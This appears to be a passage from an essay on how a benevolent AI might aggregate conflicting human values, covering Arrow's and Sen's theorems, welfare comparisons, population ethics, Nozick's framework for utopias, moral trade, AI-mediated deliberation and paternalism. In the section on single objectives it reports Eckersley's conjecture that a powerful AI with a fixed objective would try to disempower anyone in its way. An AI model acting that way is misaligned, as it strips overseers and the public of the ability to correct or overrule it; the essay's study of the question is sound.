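Ann and Cara prefer the reserve to the shrine. Ann and Ben prefer the shrine to the racetrack. Ben and Cara prefer the racetrack to the reserve. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle, and whatever the AI builds, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the result depends on the order of the votes. If the reserve faces the shrine first, it wins that round and then loses to the racetrack, but if the shrine faces the racetrack first, the reserve wins the final round.

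The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might reasonably have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, with ties allowed.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
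- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are two or more people and at least three options. Majority voting fails the second condition. Awarding points by each option's place on a voter's list avoids cycles, but it fails the fifth condition and rewards lying. In one example with four options, A has 10 points and B has 11. A voter who honestly ranks A first and B second can move B to the bottom of her list, which cuts B's score to 9 and makes A the winner.

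Greater intelligence cannot produce a rule that Arrow proved impossible, but an AI that already knew everyone's rankings wouldn't need a rule that works for every possible combination. That wouldn't help in the valley, where the actual rankings produce the cycle, but many disputes are easier to resolve. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby wants it warm. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like this along a single scale, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

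A dispute over tax rates may fit this pattern, but a dispute over whether a valley is sacred probably won't, though some evidence suggests that discussion brings people closer to a shared scale. Voters could instead grade the options rather than rank them, and the AI could choose the option with the highest median grade. This works only if everyone means roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor", so it already involves a comparison between people.

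### Two people and one book

Arrow's conditions don't include individual rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) considered choices that a society should leave to the individual whatever the majority prefers, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He proved that protecting even a few such choices can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

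His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom later writers call Lewd and Prude. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and likes it least if nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. The proof has three steps:

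1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's. He prefers to read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's. He prefers not to, so society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society must do the same.

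Together these steps rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", and "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which is a cycle. Sen's general theorem is that no rule can handle all possible preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimity, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. Knowing how strongly Lewd and Prude feel would not help, because the three steps hold however strong their feelings are.

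Unanimity is the easiest condition to give up here. It is persuasive when people agree about their own lives, but Lewd and Prude agree only because each has a nosy preference about the other's reading. If an AI let each man decide for himself, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not. Both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not, and they might strike a bargain to get that result. Some critics also think Sen misdescribed rights. In their view, rights allow a person to act but do not determine how society ranks the results. That may remove the formal paradox, but an AI still could not promise both to protect private choices and to deliver whatever everyone prefers.

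### Comparing people's welfare

Arrow allowed his rules to use only rankings, so Ann's mild preference for a reserve counts the same as a desperate one. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately would not avoid Arrow's result. To avoid it, a planner also has to compare one person's welfare with another's. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen points out that without such comparisons, nobody can draw interesting conclusions about inequality either.

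An AI might become much better than people at comparing different people's welfare. How much better depends partly on what welfare is, since health and friendships are easier to observe than the intensity of a private pleasure. If the AI made these comparisons perfectly, it would escape Arrow's theorem, but it would still need an aggregation rule. For example, if it had accurate welfare scores for three people under each of three policies, it would need a rule for combining those scores to rank the policies.

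| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Z | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 192 |

A planner that maximises the sum of people's welfare, as classical utilitarians recommend, chooses X. One that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible chooses Y. This rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his to resources such as income rather than welfare. A planner that maximises the product of people's welfare chooses Z.

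Each rule has a drawback. Choosing X over Z gives two people two more points each and takes two from the person who has least. Choosing Y over Z takes three points each from two people to give the third person two, and the rule that favours Y would do so even if Z offered the first two a million points each. Maximising the product seems a sensible compromise, because losing a point lowers the product more when the loser has less. Under Z, taking a point from the third person cuts the product from 192 to 128, while taking one from the first cuts it to 168. But the choice of policy depends on where the scale starts. If the scale's zero were ten points lower, the same lives would each score ten points more. X would then have a product of 4,400 and Z 4,212, so the planner would switch to X. To use this rule, the AI would need to know which life counts as zero.

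Mistakes in comparing people's welfare can also change the choice. If the AI had underrated the third person's welfare by a factor of four, the true sums would be 24 for X, 30 for Y and 28 for Z, and the utilitarian choice would move from X to Y. Better measurement could correct that error, but it could not settle whether the AI should maximise the sum. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed that if levels and differences of welfare are comparable but zero has no special meaning, a few plausible conditions leave only two kinds of rule, those that maximise the sum and those that put the worst-off first. These two kinds of rule disagree most sharply in the table.

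### Should the AI have a single objective?

An AI could turn its chosen rule into an objective function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and then act to maximize the score. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not work this way. He accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, since an AI might be able to compare people's preferences. He relies instead on theorems in population ethics, which concern choices that affect who will exist. A health service makes such choices when it divides its money between fertility treatment and care for the old.

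One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a very happy population, say a million people whose lives each score 100. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds a vast number of people whose lives score 1 and are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so this seems no worse. The second step puts everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, this benefits far more people than it harms and removes the inequality, so it also seems no worse. The third step raises everyone to 3, which is clearly better. Together, the steps imply that a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than the original million. Yet many people believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of such lives.

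These four judgements form a cycle, so an AI that ranked every outcome consistently would have to reject at least one. Learning its objective from people would not help, because people make all four. Some philosophers accept the surprising conclusion about the vast population. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into an AI while people remain so uncertain and divided.

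He proposes making the objective itself uncertain. In one version, the AI can judge that two outcomes are not equal even though neither is better, much as Berlin might. At least two of the comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because if only one did, the others would determine it. In the other version, the AI assigns probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a quarter or more. This version fits a monist more naturally, since the AI can treat its uncertainty as ignorance of the correct ranking.

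Eckersley suggests that an AI uncertain about its objective could ask people, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. If two patients need the last hospital bed, for example, doing nothing is the worst choice. He also conjectures that a powerful AI with a fixed, open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in its way, while an uncertain one would be more tolerant. He has not proved this, but a planner that was sure it knew what was best for everyone would have little reason to let people overrule it.

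### What people would want if they knew more

People might also conflict less if they understood their situation better. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. For example, a father might refuse a vaccine for his daughter because he believes it is poisonous, but he wants her to be healthy, so he would want her to have it if he knew it was safe. The AI would work out these better-informed wishes for everyone and act where they agreed.

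Yudkowsky allowed that people might disagree about some things. In a passage quoted by Brian Tomasik (2017), Yudkowsky imagines that people all want to avoid being eaten by an AI whose goal is to make paper clips, but prefer different pizza toppings. A friendly AI should then stop the paper-clip maker and let people choose their own toppings.

Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, objects that many values, unlike preferences for toppings, concern how other people live. Some people regard strip clubs as a basic freedom, while others think they degrade women. If the AI leaves the clubs alone, it favors the first group. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the related point that growing wealth may be enough for people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world.

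More reflection might bring the two sides together, as a monist would expect, but a pluralist has no reason to think it must. The result could also depend on how the AI carried out the reflection. A devout woman might end up with different convictions if she first spent ten years reading sceptical philosophers than if she first spent them in prayer. The AI would have to decide which of these counted as thinking longer. Where the improved wishes still conflicted, it would again need an aggregation rule. Some critics also deny that humanity has a single will to discover.

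Yudkowsky answers that an AI can help people even if they don't agree on everything, since it could at least give starving people a pizza they like. Tomasik accepts this. The proposal works best for basic needs, where almost everyone's informed wishes probably agree, and helps least with the conflicts that remain when everyone has plenty.

### How much could one moral error cost?

These disagreements would matter less if any rich and free society were about as good as a society could be. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this is unlikely. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth with its natural environment restored. They ask whether it would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly reach.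 A future falls below half if an even chance of either that best future or extinction would be better than having the future in question for certain.

They think a single moral error could push even this utopia below half. If most future minds are digital, people own them like software, and those minds matter morally, society could be wronging most of its members without its human citizens noticing. An error about wellbeing could do as much damage, and no choice is safe on every theory. If the AI filled the world with blissful minds that had no friends or autonomy, and an objective list theory was true, almost everything of value would be missing. If hedonism was true, a world of rich and varied human lives might waste resources that could have produced far more bliss.

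Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others would score 0.034, and one at the top thousandth would score about 0.48. If four factors were perfect and the fifth was 0.1, the future would score 0.1, compared with 0.82 if the model averaged the factors instead of multiplying them.

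The model's result therefore depends on multiplying. That seems right for some combinations, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony, but wrong for others, since a society with dull art and excellent medicine would still have most of what people need.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's more general argument depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. They also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so even a society that used all those galaxies would fall short unless it devoted most of the resources to something very specific.

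Some moral views limit how much good humanity can add. This makes a mostly great future easier to reach only if the limit is low enough for humanity to get near it, and even then it depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose a view counts them separately, with a similar limit on each, and one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit. If a civilisation across all 10²² reachable stars devoted one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to something terrible, it would get more than halfway to the lower limit, so the civilisation as a whole could not be mostly great. If the view instead subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, such a tiny fraction hardly matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this version is easier to satisfy, but they think it has other serious problems. For instance, when vast amounts of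 good and bad almost cancel out, a tiny change in the balance could move the future from worthless to nearly ideal.

The argument also assumes that, for any two futures or gambles between them, either one is better or they are equally good. Berlin would reject that. If several good societies are incommensurable, there may be no single best future to measure the others against, and it may make no sense to say that one of them has lost 90 per cent of its value. A pluralist could still agree that mistreating billions of digital minds would be a catastrophe.

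People in common-sense utopia could be flourishing even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, because much of the loss they describe is good lives that never exist. Their more troubling point for a planner is that people might adapt to a mediocre society, or even redesign their own preferences to be satisfied with it. An AI that relied on surveys would then find nothing wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill still leave open a great future, since people might converge on the right values or get most of what they want by trading with each other.

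### Rival utopias

Tomasik is more pessimistic about agreement, because one group's utopia can horrify another group. Some people would want everyone to be free even to do evil, while others would say a world containing such evil was not a utopia. Nature lovers might want to simulate wild ecosystems, with predators and suffering prey. Some people would want to fix good values permanently so that later generations could not lose them, while others would consider any permanent set of values a tyranny.

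Resources could stay scarce even without the population growth Schwitzgebel predicts. A hedonistic utilitarian could want as much matter as possible turned into computers running happy minds, and no amount of wealth would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some environmentalists might want most of the reachable universe left as a nature reserve. An AI could divide the stars between the two, but each would regard the other's share as a terrible waste.

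Tomasik also argues from history that democracy and the internet disappointed the people who expected them to transform society. This is weaker evidence about a benevolent AI, because he blames much of the disappointment on money, influence and uninformed voters. For similar reasons, he expects the powerful to dominate any bargain over the future. A benevolent AI could prevent that by giving everyone equal weight, but it would still have to decide who "everyone" includes. The best outcome Tomasik can imagine is a compromise that most groups would not find atrocious. People who believe that simple computer processes can suffer would still find it atrocious, since any advanced civilisation would run enormous numbers of these processes.

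## Could people settle their conflicts themselves, with AI's help?

An AI would have less need to rank everyone's values if people could settle more of their conflicts themselves. They could move apart and live under different rules, trade concessions with people they disagree with, or work out a common position with an AI as mediator. These methods can prevent a good deal of conflict, but someone still has to decide who may leave a community and on what terms, who owns what at the start, and whose interests count.

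### A framework for many utopias

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked readers to imagine the society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Ayn Rand and their own parents. He did not believe that one society could suit them all. He concluded that utopia would be "a framework for utopias", in which people may form any community they like and leave it for another, but may not force a way of life on anyone else.

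The communities themselves could be strict. A kibbutz could bar members from keeping their own earnings, and a religious village could restrict what its members read, because members accepted those terms when they joined. Some communities would empty while others grew or split, and people would copy the ones that worked.

Nozick thought this trial and error would be the best way to find the ideal society even if there were only one. He compared people who try to design it in advance to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and insisted on trying ideas in practice, not just on a computer. A superintelligent AI might weaken that argument by predicting how a community would turn out, but it would not weaken his main argument, which is that people differ. If Berlin was right that every good society lacks something another one has, separate communities would let people choose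 what they least mind going without.

The framework is based on an imaginary model. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains that people in this model can leave a world or create a new one without any effort or loss. Nozick conceded that in reality the number of communities would be limited, so many people would find none that matched their values exactly. AI could narrow the gap by making it cheap to build a town for a few hundred people with the same unusual wishes, but it could not duplicate the hill that two religions claim.

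Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Staunch traditionalists start a colony that shows only wholesome films. People who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

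The doughnut example helps explain why Alexander wants separate communities and not just individual freedom. Telling a dieter that nobody is forcing her to eat a doughnut doesn't help much, because other people's choices affect what temptations she faces. But if a society bans whatever does indirect harm, its members will argue endlessly about what counts, and the stronger side will suppress the weaker. Alexander would rather let people who want a stricter culture have it in a separate community.

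A common government with few powers prevents wars among the islands, stops pollution that damages other islands, keeps communities from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen, guarantees everyone free passage out, and protects children. The story depends on a wizard and a great deal of empty land, and Alexander doubts that the idea is practical. But a benevolent AI confined to keeping the peace could do much of the wizard's job, so the most important objections here are those that would apply even to an honest and competent government.

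### Who could really leave?

Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick thought somebody must make sure they know about other ways of life, but he saw that a community might not want its children to learn about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He left the problem unsolved. Alexander's government makes every child take a class about the other islands, taught by a government representative. If the daughter of conservative Christians turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to an embassy and get a free flight to an island that suits her.

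This would protect the daughter, but it isn't neutral, because the government would be ranking a child's freedom to choose above her parents' wish to raise her in their faith. The parents may regard the "non-brainwashed view of the world" that the teacher is supposed to give as indoctrination. A community that depends on its children not knowing the alternatives might not survive once they learn about them. Although the ranking is easy to defend, it is a value judgment, and the archipelago could not work without it.

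For adults, it is much harder to leave a community than to decline to join one. Once someone has lived in a place for decades, a new rule there affects her much as a new law affects a citizen. Nozick suggested that people joining a community could demand a contract that promised them compensation for later changes, and could use the money to move. But people born there would not have signed such a contract. He also raised, but did not resolve, the case of a man whose community paid for his training on condition that he used it at home.

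Alexander doubts that a right to leave does much in practice. Americans can move fairly easily to Canada, or to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but very few do so for political reasons. Alexander thinks property, jobs, friends and family keep people where they are, though perhaps most are content or find the differences too small to be worth the trouble. An AI could find an emigrant a house, translate for her and replace her income, but if her sister and oldest friends wanted to stay, she might still have to choose between living by her beliefs and living near them.

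A right to leave can also help people who stay. Alexander argues that an oppressive community would have to treat its members better once they could all leave. His example is a factory owner who loses his workers to a communally owned factory down the road. But if machines did the work, the owner would lose little when people left, so he would have less reason to treat them well.

### What happens on the next island

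Nozick's framework includes a central authority that prevents invasions, settles disputes between communities and enforces the right to leave. He offered no new ideas about how to control it. Laukkonen and colleagues, writing about AI, call for many centres of oversight instead of one. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks even a minimal state would protect the framework poorly. The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his objection that such a state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities with little to spare, and rule on how people may leave.

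Wealth from AI would make the taxes easy to bear, but people would still dispute the rulings. For example, a commune may collapse if a woman who leaves takes her share of the land, but she may not dare to leave if she has to go with nothing.

Separation works best for conflicts over nosy preferences. Nozick denied that people are harmed merely by knowing that others live in ways they find offensive, even if it makes them very unhappy. The man who wants his neighbour to go to church could move to a town of churchgoers, and would have no claim against people elsewhere who don't go. Nozick accepted that separation would never satisfy anyone who wants to force everybody into one way of life.

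His answer is less convincing when the objector thinks somebody else is the victim. Some people regard eating meat as equivalent to murder. If the next island farms pigs, telling these people to mind their own business is, to them, like telling an abolitionist to ignore slavery abroad. The pigs can't ask the embassy for a flight out, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. The central authority would have to decide which beings can be wronged before it could leave the islands alone, and people disagree deeply about that.

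### Trading across moral differences

People who have to live together may still be able to trade. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty as long as he doesn't eat meat. Both make a small sacrifice and think the world is better for the trade.

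Groups can do the same with things they share. Suppose nature lovers and pilgrims each control half of a wetland and half of a hill. On their own scale, the nature lovers value the whole wetland at 8 and the whole hill at 2. The pilgrims value the wetland at 2 and the hill at 8. Half of either place is worth half as much.

| Arrangement | Value to nature lovers | Value to pilgrims |
|---|---|---|
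| Each group keeps half of both places | 5 | 5 |
| Nature lovers take the wetland and pilgrims take the hill | 8 | 8 |
| Pilgrims threaten to dry out the wetland and get the hill for nothing | 4 | 9 |
| Pilgrims own both places from the start | 0 | 10 |

Each group goes from 5 to 8 by giving up the place it values less. Nobody has to compare the nature lovers' welfare with the pilgrims', because each group looks only at its own numbers. This is an advantage over adding up everyone's welfare, although the groups would still have to bargain if several deals were better for both. But the swap works only because the groups prefer different places. If both valued the hill at 8 and the wetland at 2, whichever group took the wetland would fall from 5 to 2.

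Even direct opponents can sometimes gain from a deal. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel each other out, both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two original donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, so the deal is better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's campaign.

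Politicians often trade votes like this. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader swap votes between states, so that more of Gore's votes would be in states where they might change the result. A site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place. Most people never make a moral trade, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Deposits and occasional checks help with the first problem, but no contract can solve the second.

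In an Effective Altruism Forum essay on AI's possible benefits, Rudolf and Florence expect AI agents to make agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce. Two countries fighting over land could have their agents simulate the war and settle based on the likely result. This could save many lives, but the country likely to win would get better terms whether or not its claim was just. An AI might also help with Victoria's second problem by predicting what Paul would have eaten without the deal, if he let it study him closely enough.

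### When trade works and what spoils it

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade than in moral agreement. They think today's broad agreement on health and wealth is misleading, because those goods help with almost any aim. Once people have plenty of both, a hedonist might pursue pure bliss with hardly any desires, which has little value to someone who thinks satisfying desires is what matters. They compare moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles.

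Trade can give each side most of what it wants when the two sides want mostly different things. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a happy society across the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get close to their ideal future. People can also gain from trade if some want benefits soon and others can wait. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides, as when people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom agree to create beings that are blissful and wise.

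Trade achieves much less when each side always wants more resources and has exact requirements for using them. Two groups that worship different gods may agree about almost everything else, but neither has any use for a temple to the other's god, so either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other group.

Threats are a more serious danger. In an example from Forethought's essay, Alice does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. The third row of the table shows why threats are tempting. If the pilgrims can dry out the whole wetland by draining their half, they can threaten to do so. The nature lovers would lose 4, so they may hand over their half of the hill, which is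 worth only 1 to them, and get nothing in return. The pilgrims would then have 9, more than the 8 they would get from an honest swap.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the right moral views would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who do. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could also cancel much of the future's value. An AI could forbid threats, but it would have to distinguish them from hard bargaining. Suppose the pilgrims offer to give up a plan to drain their half for a car park if they are paid. They may have always meant to drain it, or they may have come up with the plan only to get paid, and the two cases look much alike. To tell them apart, the AI would need to know what the pilgrims would have done if there had been no chance of payment, which is the same problem it faced with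 Victoria.

Unequal starting power can also prevent trade. In the last row of the table, the pilgrims own everything. They care much less about the wetland than the nature lovers do, but the nature lovers have nothing to offer for it, so no trade takes place. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view, and that a majority could ban something a minority values highly. Waiting to bargain could also make agreement much harder, because people who would settle today for a comfortable life might want more and more of everything once they were very rich.

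An AI could give everyone an equal share before the trading began. But it would first have to decide whether equal shares were fair to people with unequal needs, and whether animals or digital minds should get a share. People can't settle those questions by trading, because they can't trade until they know what they own.

### Agreeing on a statement

Some disputes are about a rule that everyone has to share. For example, the United States used to allocate donated kidneys according to how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add, which critics thought unfair to some groups. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new formula, with ten variables, that doctors and patient groups widely praised. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI could make such deliberation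 faster and open it to far more people.

Their main evidence is the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers, including several of the same people, presented in 2024. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. A round took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

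1. Each participant wrote a short opinion with reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the most promising statements.
4. Participants ranked these statements and criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, participants ranked those, and they then chose between the old winner and the new one.

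The machine therefore still relies on an aggregation rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule. But the machine can draft new options, while voters in an ordinary election can only choose from those on the ballot.

The researchers trained the system on data from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom and compared it with human mediators. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would be a tie, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues report that participants also saw the AI's statements as more impartial, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.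 The findings also held in a demographically representative British sample.

DeepMind's earlier paper *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) tested whether AI could find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. People played an online investment game in groups of four. They started with unequal sums and decided how much to pay into a common fund, which grew before it was divided among them. The AI learned to divide the fund by trying to win players' votes, and a majority preferred its rule to rules that people had designed. The AI's rule favoured players who paid in a large share of what they had, so someone who gave all four of her coins could do better than someone who gave five out of ten. It gave little to players who contributed little.

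Unlike the participants who wrote about the voting age, these players had money at stake, but they all wanted more coins. The game shows that AI can find a popular way to divide a prize, which is easier than reconciling people who disagree about what is worth having. A majority vote is also weak evidence of how the losers would feel about living under the rule for years.

Critics of the Habermas Machine doubt that it should aim for agreement. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the debate, Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that the choice of training data, target and aggregation method already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that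 the machine does not inform participants. It looks for common ground on the assumption that they are already informed, so a group could agree on something false.

A group can also agree on a statement without settling the dispute behind it. People on both sides of the voting-age question might endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and better civic education, but lawmakers would still have to choose 16 or 18. A participant may have to give up a great deal to keep to a settlement that goes against her, while endorsing a statement requires no such sacrifice. Tessler and colleagues say that the process may do little to build trust or empathy because the participants never meet. They leave open whether people need trust and empathy to accept an agreement in the long run, but people in a dispute over a sacred hill very probably do.

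It is also uncertain whether the method would work for a whole society. With thousands of opinions to reconcile, the system might win approval by writing something short and bland. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. People could check the statement at every stage, but the researchers have not yet shown that this process works.

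Participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf instead. Many more people could then take part, but they would miss the discussion that sometimes changes people's minds. A woman whose representative conceded overnight might wake up with the same opinion as before and see no reason to accept the result.

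## When does promoting a person's flourishing become paternalism?

An AI that negotiates for someone has to judge what she wants. An AI meant to make her life go well may also conclude that what she wants is bad for her. It then has to choose between helping her get it and trying to stop her.

### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), by Gerald Dworkin, defines paternalism by three conditions. An act is paternalistic towards a person if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them.

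A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own protection meets all three. Lying and withholding information can also count as interference, so a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient is acting paternalistically. The other person need not object or even know, which matters for an AI working in the background. If it quietly dropped a risky investment from the list it showed a saver, he might never learn that the investment was an option.

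Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure a person is acting knowingly and freely. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, and then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

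Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with a seat belt, forcing her to wear one serves an aim she already has. But if a motorcyclist cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety, forcing him to wear a helmet overrides his aim. Similarly, restraining a man who wants to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground is easier to justify than restraining one who wants to jump because he values spontaneity.

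Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which may include her "ideal" self, and judging her by a standard from outside it. An AI could blur this distinction by telling a motorcyclist who objects to a helmet rule that his ideal self would choose the helmet. This would present the rule as help with his own aims, and he could hardly prove otherwise.

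Moral theories differ on when paternalism is wrong. Kantians often reject it altogether, because it fails to respect adults as people who can reason for themselves. Consequentialists allow it when it does more good than harm. Contractualists allow what everyone would agree to in advance if they were suitably informed. For example, people who know they might become depressed could agree to let others stop them from killing themselves while someone finds out whether they are ill.

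### Mill's two arguments

Mill's first argument against interference is that people usually know their own interests best. He wrote that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Mill also thought the public would probably interfere in the wrong places, because it tends to mistake its own tastes for other people's good.

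A benevolent AI would have much less of either weakness. It could read a man's blood tests, remember how his last three diets ended, and feel no disgust at what he eats. He would still have the best access to his own feelings, but the AI could ask about them and might predict better than he could how he will feel next year. Mill's argument is about who is more likely to be right, so it weakens as AI improves. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* points out that even in Mill's day the argument could create only a presumption against interfering.

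The second argument is that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. In the chapter of *On Liberty* on individuality, Mill says that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use. He accepts that someone could be guided along a good path without using it, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, try court cases and say prayers. He thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, even though he considers the people of his day poor specimens of what humans could become.

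This argument still applies if the AI knows more than the person, because Mill is concerned with what the person does. Even if an AI chose a woman's career, friends and opinions well, she would not have made a life of her own. In the terms used earlier, running one's own life is a constitutive good.

The argument is much stronger for some choices than for others. Few people grow wiser by comparing forty insurance policies, and someone who leaves that to an AI may have more time to think about whether to have children. The argument also permits some paternalism, because respect for choice gives no reason to help someone give up every later choice. For that reason, Mill thought the law was right to refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery.

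### Nudges and choice engines

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a milder way to help people who choose badly, which they call a nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension scheme while letting them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism and say it steers people towards their own goals. They add that some influence is unavoidable, since the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. On Dworkin's definition, many nudges, such as a warning on a cigarette packet, are not paternalism because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty.

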